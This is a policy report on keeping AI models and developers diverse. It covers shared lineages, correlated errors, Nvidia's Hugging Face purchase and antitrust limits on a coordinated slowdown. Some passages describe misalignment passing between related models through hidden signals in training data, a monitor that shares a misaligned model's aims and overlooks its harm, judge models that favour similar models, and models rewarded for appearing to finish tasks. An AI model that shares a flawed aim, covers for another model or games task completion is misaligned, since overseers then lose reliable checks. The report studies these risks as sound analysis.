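# Policy levers for preserving diversity among frontier AI models and developers

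## What diversity among AI models means and why anyone would protect it

Diversity among AI models is the degree to which the AI systems in use differ in who trained them, what data and methods were used, and which underlying model they were built from. It has become a policy question because training a leading model costs so much that few organisations do it, while many products are built on each one. If most of the world's systems descended from one model or training recipe, a hidden flaw in it could appear in all of them at once and cause a correlated failure, in which several models fail in the same way or at the same time because of a shared cause. Governments have tools that could keep several models and developers in existence, but the protection this provides depends on how independent the models are.

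### How developers make models, and what relatives inherit

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the first and most expensive stage, it trains a large neural network to predict text, and usually images and code, from a vast collection. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent and shapes its behaviour, using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and practice on tasks whose results can be checked.

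Most organisations that offer an AI product skip the first stage. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work), and anyone may download these open-weight models. Training such a model further, or altering its weights in some other way, produces a derivative. A base model and all its derivatives form a lineage. Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so that the student takes on some of the teacher's abilities without any copying of weights. Two models with separate weights may therefore be closely related. Two lineages are independent to the degree that they share no weights, training data or teacher model. By that standard, probably no two large models are fully independent, since the major developers all train on much of the same public internet.

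A derivative model starts from its parent's weights, and further training changes some of the parent's behaviors but not others. Many inherited flaws are mundane, such as a gap in knowledge or a tendency to fail a certain kind of trick question. The flaw that drives the safety debate is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

The best evidence that misalignment can spread between related models comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which earlier work had found makes models behave badly far outside programming. They then had this "teacher" model generate sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that was not a plain sequence, along with 34 numbers that have unpleasant associations, such as 666, and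 trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. This "student" gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate among students of aligned teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and every visible sign of misalignment, the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

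In a parallel experiment with harmless traits, such as a fondness for owls, students reliably picked up the trait only from teachers with the same starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, but they reportedly share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the pattern. Suppose a teacher has moved a small step from a starting point it shares with a student. Training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, then moves the student at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's step or, at worst, at right angles to it. Models that share a base can therefore pass each other flaws that nobody would find by reading the training data.

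Researchers disagree about how far the effect reaches. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models, provided that the teacher was asked a wide range of questions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect, in its title, to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The first finding would mean that separate base models block the effect less reliably than Cloud and colleagues suggest, while the second would mean that the danger arises in fewer cases.

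Systems built on the same base model also do not always fail in the same ways. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with shared parts tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had that effect. Sharing a base model had it only sometimes, depending on how the model was adapted. Training a thin layer on top of the unchanged model produced more uniform failures than retraining the whole model. The models were small by present standards, but the result suggests that how developers adapt a base model can affect how much the resulting systems fail alike.

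### The safety argument

The argument for diversity is that if models differ in origin, a flaw in one is less likely to be in all of them, and people can use the unaffected models to respond. If one lineage turned out to be misaligned, systems from other lineages would not join in the harm. People could use them to inspect the misaligned model's code, watch its actions and keep essential services running while engineers withdraw it. If there were only one lineage, the monitoring model would have the same unintended aim as the model it monitors, and so might have a reason to overlook harmful behavior.

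When several AI agents check a piece of work and all approve it, their agreement normally counts as evidence that the work is sound. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that agents with a shared origin may all be wrong together, and that this failure is indistinguishable from successful confirmation. The institute's argument is about reliability, not misaligned aims, but the same reasoning applies to a monitor that shares the aims of the system it monitors.

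Diversity protects against a bad model only if the sound systems are capable enough to notice what it is doing, they have access to the places where it acts, and people believe them over the bad model, which may be more persuasive. Diversity also helps only against harms that require most systems to fail together. If one bad model could do irreparable damage alone, each additional developer increases the chance that someone produces it. This is the main argument for having fewer developers.

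### Companies, base models, methods and deployed systems

"Diversity" can refer to variety among at least four things: the companies that develop AI, the base models that exist, the methods developers use to train them, and the systems in use. A policy can increase one kind of diversity without changing the others. If an antitrust authority blocks a merger, the two companies stay separate, but both may keep building products on the same open-weight base model. A ministry that signs contracts with four vendors has four deployed systems, but they may all derive from the same base model. A state that pays for a new base model increases the number of base models, but it adds little variety of method if the team follows the standard recipe, and it doesn't change which systems are in use if nobody adopts the model.

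Nuclear engineers have met this problem with pumps and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns analysts in its handbook on assessing accident risk at reactors that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". It also records a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which had motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps to supply water in an emergency. Both types had the same sort of packing, the material that seals the pump's shaft, and the packing failed in both.

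### Counting lineages

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Four vendors with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. The effective number of lineages uses the same arithmetic on a different object. It takes the share of usage that belongs to each lineage, written as a fraction s, and divides one by the sum of the squares:

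effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

When shares are equal, the effective number equals the plain count, so four vendors that each have a quarter of the market and their own base model give an effective number of 4. If three of them instead build on the same base model, the vendors' HHI is still 2,500 because their market shares have not changed. But the shares by lineage become 75% and 25%, so the effective number of lineages is 1 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 1.6. An antitrust economist would still count four competitors, even though a safety analyst would find fewer than two effective lineages.

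The index responds slowly to small newcomers. If a publicly funded model took 5% of usage from a lineage that previously had everything, the effective number would rise only from 1 to about 1.1. That small rise fairly reflects how exposed users would be to a flaw in the dominant lineage, but it understates the newcomer's value as an independent checker, which requires very little market share. The formula also treats any two lineages as either identical or wholly separate, so four base models that all learned from one teacher would still score 4.

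Reliability engineers handle partial dependence with common-cause models. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from an engineering-software company, sets out the simplest kind, in which a common cause, when it occurs, knocks out every component in the group. Let Q be the chance that any one component fails, and β (beta) the fraction of that chance that comes from the common cause. For small values, the chance that all n components fail is approximately

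βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

If three AI models each have a 10% chance of some serious flaw, and those risks are independent, the chance that all three have it is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each model's risk comes from a cause they all share, the chance is about 5%, fifty times as high.

| Number of models | All flawed, no shared cause | All flawed, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
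| 2 | 1% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

A fourth model barely helps, because adding models can't reduce the chance that the shared cause makes them all flawed. Reducing the shared part does help. With three models and a β of one tenth, the chance that all are flawed drops to about 1.1%. A new developer who uses the same data, teacher model and methods as everyone else therefore adds little safety, while one who uses different ones may add a good deal. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured β for misalignment.

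### How alike the models already are

Researchers have measured a related quantity, how often different models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (349 models, about 12,000 multiple-choice questions), and Stanford University's HELM (71 models, about 14,000 questions). They compared models in pairs and looked only at questions both models got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On HELM, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

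Kim and colleagues then asked what made two models more alike. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points of agreement, and sharing an architecture (the design of the network) added about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while each standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5. More accurate models' mistakes therefore coincided more, whoever made the models. This is discouraging for any policy that counts only companies. In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked independently. Some of those applicants were no doubt weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the gap is not all due to error.

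Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a more careful measure. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right, or both wrong, on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of that accuracy from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest possible excess, so a score of 0 means independence. It also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with capability.

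The same paper also tested whether one model can oversee another. Nine models acted as judges and marked the free-form answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after correcting for the marked models' actual accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71% of the answers of a small Qwen model and 67% of those of a larger model by Meta, although the Meta model was more accurate. This matters for the second half of the safety argument, because an overseer from a different company is of limited use if it accepts the same mistakes as correct.

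*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes how much of this excess agreement is real. (Nikhil Garg was also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues.) Both earlier papers compare the observed agreement with a baseline that ignores how hard each question is. But if some questions are easy and others hard, models will succeed and fail together even if they have no connection to each other. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every test-taker. On HELM, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

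In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, and those models looked independent of one another. The correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models. The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model in the sample has the same weakness, it classes the affected questions as hard and finds no correlation left to explain. The low figure on HELM could therefore mean that there is little monoculture, or so much that it cannot be detected in the data. The Hugging Face collection is more varied, and its models fell into two clusters that matched their origin better than their accuracy or their strength in any subject, so Jo and colleagues accept that some monoculture exists there. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

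Whether the baseline for correlated errors should account for case difficulty depends on the question. If a hospital's three models all miss the same diagnosis, the hospital has suffered a correlated failure whether or not the case was hard. But difficulty matters a lot to someone deciding whether to pay for a fourth model lineage, because if the three models missed the diagnosis only because the case was hard, a fourth would probably miss it too.

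Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer some evidence that real differences between models reduce joint failure. They had 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, answer 100 open-ended prompts up to 50 times each, and measured how similar two models' texts were by how well a compression program shrinks them together. They corrected for letter frequencies by repeating the measurement with scrambled text. Then they tested whether this similarity predicted shared errors on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, a drop of 48%. Similarity of meaning did not predict such a drop. However, even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance. The baseline accounts for tempting wrong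 options but not fully for hard questions, so part of the objection by Jo and colleagues still stands.

Diversity among models can be useful even when their errors are only partly independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and made many of the same mistakes. They had AI coding agents, running models from several companies, write 48 versions, and tested each on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Taking a majority vote among three versions removed errors that only one of them made, but not those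 they shared. It still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version.

Combining the answers of several models does not always improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model alone. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to pick out a correct answer that only a few models gave.

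All of this evidence concerns answers to test questions, but the safety argument is about aims. Two models may get the same geometry question wrong because they learned from the same web pages, yet behave quite differently with unsupervised access to a bank's computers because their developers post-trained them differently. Conversely, two models that make different mistakes might share an unintended aim if both developers rewarded, say, the appearance of a finished task. None of these studies measured aims across developers. Cloud and colleagues come closest, and their result favours separate base models, but they planted the misalignment deliberately and observed its spread, rather than testing whether two developers would arrive at the same bad aim separately. The test results are a good reason to doubt that models are independent just because different companies made them, but they are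 weak evidence either way on whether lineages would share a misaligned aim.

Governments that want more independence have several levers. Antitrust authorities can stop developers from merging or coordinating. Public agencies can buy from several suppliers, which keeps a second supplier producing and guards against vendor lock-in, a buyer's inability to change supplier without great cost or delay. States can pay for public models, including sovereign models, which are meant to free a country from dependence on foreign suppliers. They can also encourage open-weight releases, require developers to disclose where a model came from, fund kinds of AI that differ from the dominant approach, and attach safety and security conditions to public money. The rival proposal, consolidation, would gather frontier development into one or a few tightly secured projects. Some of the benefits of diversity might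 survive even then if a project kept competing teams inside it.

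## Antitrust: Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and the AI companies' request for an exemption

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, is the most direct way to keep AI developers separate, because it lets governments stop companies from combining or agreeing not to compete. Two disputes tested it in autumn 2026. The US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, should own Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Leading AI developers also wanted an exemption so that they could agree to slow AI development.

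### What Nvidia is buying

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to a Taiwanese news report, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concluded in Fortune that Nvidia values the company mainly for its position at the centre of open-source AI. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, and Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion.

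Hugging Face matters to diversity mostly as a distributor. It hosts more than 3 million models, and many organisations go there to choose a base model for a derivative. The site's owner decides which models appear first in a search, which get free computing time, and which chips its software supports first. Nvidia has an interest in all of these decisions because it sells chips and publishes its own models. It was also in talks to take over Reflection AI, a maker of open models, or to invest more in it, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

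### How merger review works

In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Companies planning a deal worth more than roughly $130 million must usually notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait 30 days. One of the two agencies reviews the deal and, if it still has doubts, sends a "second request", a demand for documents and data that can take months to answer. The companies must generally wait another 30 days after they comply. To block a merger, the agency has to persuade a federal judge that harm to competition is likely. The companies can reply that customers have alternatives, that rivals could enter the market, or that the deal would lower costs.

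The European Commission has more power once it has jurisdiction, because it decides for itself whether a deal would significantly impede effective competition. It has 25 working days for an initial review and, if it sees a serious problem, about 90 more for a full investigation. Companies can challenge its decision in the EU's General Court.

Regulators who find a problem can try to stop the deal, require the companies to sell part of the business, or accept promises about future conduct. They usually prefer a sale, since they don't need to monitor a business once it has a new owner. Promises suit deals in which the asset that concerns regulators is the reason for the purchase. When Google bought ITA, which made flight-search software, in 2011, the Justice Department allowed the deal on condition that Google keep licensing the software to rival travel sites for five years and keep those sites'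 confidential data away from its own staff. Such conditions expire and need an outside monitor while they are in force.

### Why market shares don't decide this case

Most merger cases start with the HHI, the index of market concentration. The US agencies' 2023 guidelines presume harm when a merger raises it by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If two firms have market shares of a and b per cent, their merger raises the index by

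(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

A merger between two AI developers with 25% of a market each would raise the concentration index by 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points, far above the threshold. Hugging Face sells no chips, so Nvidia's purchase does not change the index in the chip market, however large Nvidia's share. Nvidia has only a small presence in model hosting, so the index hardly changes there either.

The Justice Department would therefore have to argue that Nvidia could use its control of the channel to hurt rivals, which lawyers call foreclosure. They ask whether the buyer could foreclose rivals, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would suffer.

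Nvidia's ability to use Hugging Face against competitors is debatable. Model weights are files that anyone with permission can copy to another site, and alternatives exist, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. But developers come to Hugging Face because other developers are there, and much of the software they use fetches models from it by default. It would therefore be hard for developers to move together, even though any one of them could do so easily.

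The sums involved suggest that Nvidia has an incentive to shut out rivals. It could easily absorb the loss of all of Hugging Face's $150 million in revenue if doing so brought in more chip sales. On the other hand, it paid 86 times revenue for a site whose value depends on everyone using it, and a wide choice of open models increases demand for chips regardless of who made the models. Judges have been sceptical of foreclosure arguments before. In 2018 the Justice Department failed to stop the telecoms company AT&T from buying Time Warner, which owned channels that AT&T's rivals carried.

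The nearest precedent is Nvidia's 2020 agreement to buy Arm, a British firm that licenses chip designs to most of the industry, including Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia promised to keep licensing the designs on open terms. The FTC sued to stop the purchase in December 2021, British and EU authorities opened full investigations, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022, forfeiting a $1.25 billion deposit. Regulators opposed the purchase of a neutral supplier even though the two firms' market shares did not overlap. However, Arm may not have stayed neutral. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, says the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is using its control of essential designs against companies with which it now competes in data-centre chips. Blocking a purchase removes one motive for abusing a channel that competitors rely on,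 but an independent owner can develop the same motive.

### The inquiry and the pledge

Reuters reported on 28 October 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition in AI. According to Stan, officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department declined to comment, but said it would keep prioritising "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. As of 29 October, according to 方, it had not announced a second request or challenge. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

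These questions are part of an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍's *美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, officials are also looking at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips work more efficiently, and SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. They have also asked whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. If they found such bundling, the foreclosure argument would be much stronger, because the department could cite past conduct instead of speculating about incentives.

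Nvidia has tried to address the concern in advance. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers who build or deploy models with Hugging Face will not have to use Nvidia's chips, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA Acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 Billion*. The company also says the site will keep supporting open models from across the industry. The headline of MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* indicates that the trade news service expects this pledge to become the central issue in the reviews.

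Huang's pledge, as worded, rules out compulsion but leaves room for favouritism, which is the more likely danger on a site where users mostly take what appears first. Nvidia could keep every rival's model available while giving its own chips new features months earlier and filling the recommendations with its own models. A regulator that wanted a binding pledge could require equal technical support for rival chips, published rules for ranking models, and a barrier between Nvidia's product teams and the site's data on who downloads what. The ranking rules matter most for model diversity. The number of lineages could stay the same even if every model ran only on Nvidia chips, but the effective number would fall if the site steered users towards one base model.

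Such conditions would not be easy to enforce. China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020 on condition that Nvidia supply Chinese customers fairly and not tie products together. In September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the terms of that approval. The finding came during a trade dispute in which US export rules limited what Nvidia could sell in China, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia's honesty. But it shows that a promise about conduct can lead to a dispute years after a deal closes.

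### Whether Europe can review the deal

Ten civil society organisations have written to European competition authorities asking them to investigate. In the passage Bologa quotes, they argue that if Nvidia steers Europe's open-source AI towards its own products, Europe could go from depending on other people's models to depending on other people's chips. This argument concerns both competition and sovereignty, but merger law is much better suited to dealing with competition. The Commission can consider whether Nvidia would weaken rival chipmakers, but it has no general power to block a purchase on the grounds that it makes Europe less independent.

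The Commission may not be able to review the deal. It can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU-wide turnover. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about €129 million, at the exchange rate in Taha (2026), *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. An alternative test lowers the threshold to €100 million, with further conditions on sales in individual countries, but Hugging Face would need to earn more than three-quarters of its revenue in the EU to reach that figure. Turnover thresholds miss companies like Hugging Face, which has 18 million users but charges very few of them.

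Under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, a member state can also refer a deal below the thresholds to the Commission, a route Nvidia is challenging in court. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that a state may not refer a deal it could not review under its own law. Some states, including Italy, have since relied on national "call-in" powers, which let them demand a review of smaller deals. Italy used its power on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai and referred the case to the Commission.

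The campaign group Article 19 (2024) urged the European Commission to open a full investigation into Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. It feared that Nvidia would have the ability and incentive to deny Run:ai's software to rival chipmakers or bundle it with its own chips. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024, finding that customers had credible alternatives. Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* argued for much more aggressive enforcement because Europe relies on one chip supplier.

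Nvidia sued even though it had won approval. It argues that the Commission had no right to review the deal and, as Verdict reported, that it disregarded the earlier court ruling. Nvidia's strongest point, set out by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, is that companies cannot find out "quickly and easily" whether a country will call in a small deal. The General Court heard the case, T-15/25, in March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026), and plans to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could lose its most likely way to review the Hugging Face deal, although a country with call-in powers might still be able to examine the purchase itself. If the Commission wins, one willing member state could be enough to start an EU review.

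### Partnerships and hires that merger law may not catch

A large company can get much of what it wants from an AI developer without buying it. Cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in developers, which have spent much of the money on computing from those same companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that this makes the cloud companies the likely winners of the AI race, because developers need more and more computing no matter whose model succeeds.

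In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or equity, some consultation rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. They warned that the deals could make it harder for the two developers to switch cloud providers and for other developers to obtain computing power and engineers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

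After more than a year of investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it lacked jurisdiction to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. In the CMA's view, Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained actual control, so there was no new change of control to review. The decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless.

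Despite these ties, OpenAI and Anthropic kept training separate base models. The threat to a model lineage is more immediate when another company hires the developer's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the team at Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own large models, and paid to license its technology. Inflection remained a company but moved away from competing at the frontier. The CMA ruled that hiring a team in this way could count as a merger, then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

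American authorities are now asking similar questions about Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a rival chip designer. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company, and the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether it did so to avoid a merger review. Senators Warren and Blumenthal had raised the same concern in March 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt*, 2026). In a separate letter to both federal antitrust agencies, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cited Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI and Google's $2.4 billion deal to hire leaders of the coding company Windsurf.

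Critics of the law draw different conclusions from this pattern. Skrmetti (Tennessee's attorney general) and Frazier compare it with the years when large social media companies bought their young rivals, and say regulators are again being too passive. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect rules set in advance to work better than later antitrust cases, because concentration in AI comes from the structure of the technology. For example, a rule could forbid a cloud company from favoring its own models over its customers' models, even if it had never bought any of those companies.

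### What a bust would do

Merger review also assumes that the target would survive if the deal failed, which would be less certain if investors stopped funding AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the financial panic of 1893, companies owning about a quarter of America's railway track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into a few large systems.

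US law makes such rescues easier through the "failing firm" defence, which allows an otherwise illegal merger if the target is about to fail, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy, and has looked without success for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. A frontier developer in a crash might meet all three conditions, since few buyers could afford to keep training its models. Regulators could decide in advance what terms they would accept. They might require a buyer to keep the failing developer's base model in service for some years, or to offer the weights to others before retiring the model.

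Open weights would reduce the loss. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that research on open-weight models could become the "stranded assets" on which later innovation builds, much as a bankrupt railway leaves its track behind. But models go out of date much faster than track. Last year's weights could still be used to check other systems' work, but without a team to train a successor, the model would fall behind those the remaining firms built next.

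### The request for an exemption

The other dispute began in June 2026, when the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. The essay ended with a call for slower development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, responded that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause the institute had in mind. In August, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

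In September Amodei called for an intentional slowdown and an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together. He warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Companies took the request to Congress and federal regulators. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they wanted a broad exemption from antitrust liability to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

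The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected on 15 September. He said he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He argued that companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The administration made the same accusation with the phrase "moat-digging". Critics on the left agreed, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An American exemption would not bind European regulators, and the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, thinks competition reduces the risks of AI.

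By 21 September, the developers also faced a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, which may have harmed their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit does not prove that any such agreement existed, but it gave the companies' lawyers a concrete reason for caution.

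### Does antitrust law forbid safety agreements?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Whether an agreement between AI developers is legal therefore depends on what they want to agree to do.

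| Agreement | Likely legal risk in the US | Likely effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of dangerous behaviour or security flaws | Low | Helps users of every lineage |
| Test each other's models | Low | Makes use of differences between lineages |
| Pool safety training data | Low to moderate | Makes models more alike |
| Require every model to pass the same test before release | Moderate, and higher if outsiders cannot meet it | May push developers towards the same methods |
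| Limit training or delay releases | High | Keeps existing lineages, and may help or hurt newcomers |

Developers have undertaken several of the low-risk forms of cooperation without an exemption. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Still, companies may be avoiding useful work that would be legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation can deter joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources even when these are clearly beneficial. The size of this effect is unknown because it is hard to count the agreements that companies abandoned on legal advice.

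Antitrust law would be a real obstacle if developers agreed to slow down. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and build dangerous structures. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

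There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's four largest carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust controls to delay fitting them. The companies settled without admitting guilt. They had presented their cooperation as work for the public good, and outsiders struggled to tell whether it sped up the technology or held it back. An AI slowdown would be even harder to judge, because delay would be its stated purpose.

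The U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted a group of unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One thought that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies trade competition against safety at all, since they could then do the same for any other fashionable social goal. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how it chose the experts, so their arguments are more informative than the tally.

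Companies that want to coordinate already have several legal routes. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", which says whether the department currently intends to sue, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. They can register joint research under a law that guarantees it a rule-of-reason review and limits private damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. They can lobby together for regulation. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises, although Congress wrote that law mainly to increase production, and using it for a plan to restrict production would be unusual. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such routes leave more room for collective safety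 work than the debate suggests.

Antitrust law leaves little room for a pause that is both quick and legally secure. A business review letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can still sue for triple damages. Prompt guidance would therefore remove much of the uncertainty about testing and information sharing, but not the main risk of a slowdown agreement. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, suggests that Congress could model new protection on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. But that exemption expressly excludes exchanges about future competitive plans, and a slowdown is an agreement about such plans, so Congress would have to go well beyond the existing exemption to protect one.

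Congress could also order a slowdown. If a law limited everyone's training runs, developers could obey it without making an agreement with each other, which would avoid the antitrust problem. The law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. The developers' case for immunity is strongest if they expect the danger to arrive before Congress acts.

### Would immunity entrench the incumbents?

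Ferguson's criticism depends on the two requests being combined. If three leading developers agreed to train no larger models for a year and nobody else was bound, smaller developers could use the year to catch up, eroding the leaders' position. But if the leaders also got licensing rules that only they could afford to meet, smaller developers could not overtake them or easily enter the market, and the slowdown would protect the leaders' market shares.

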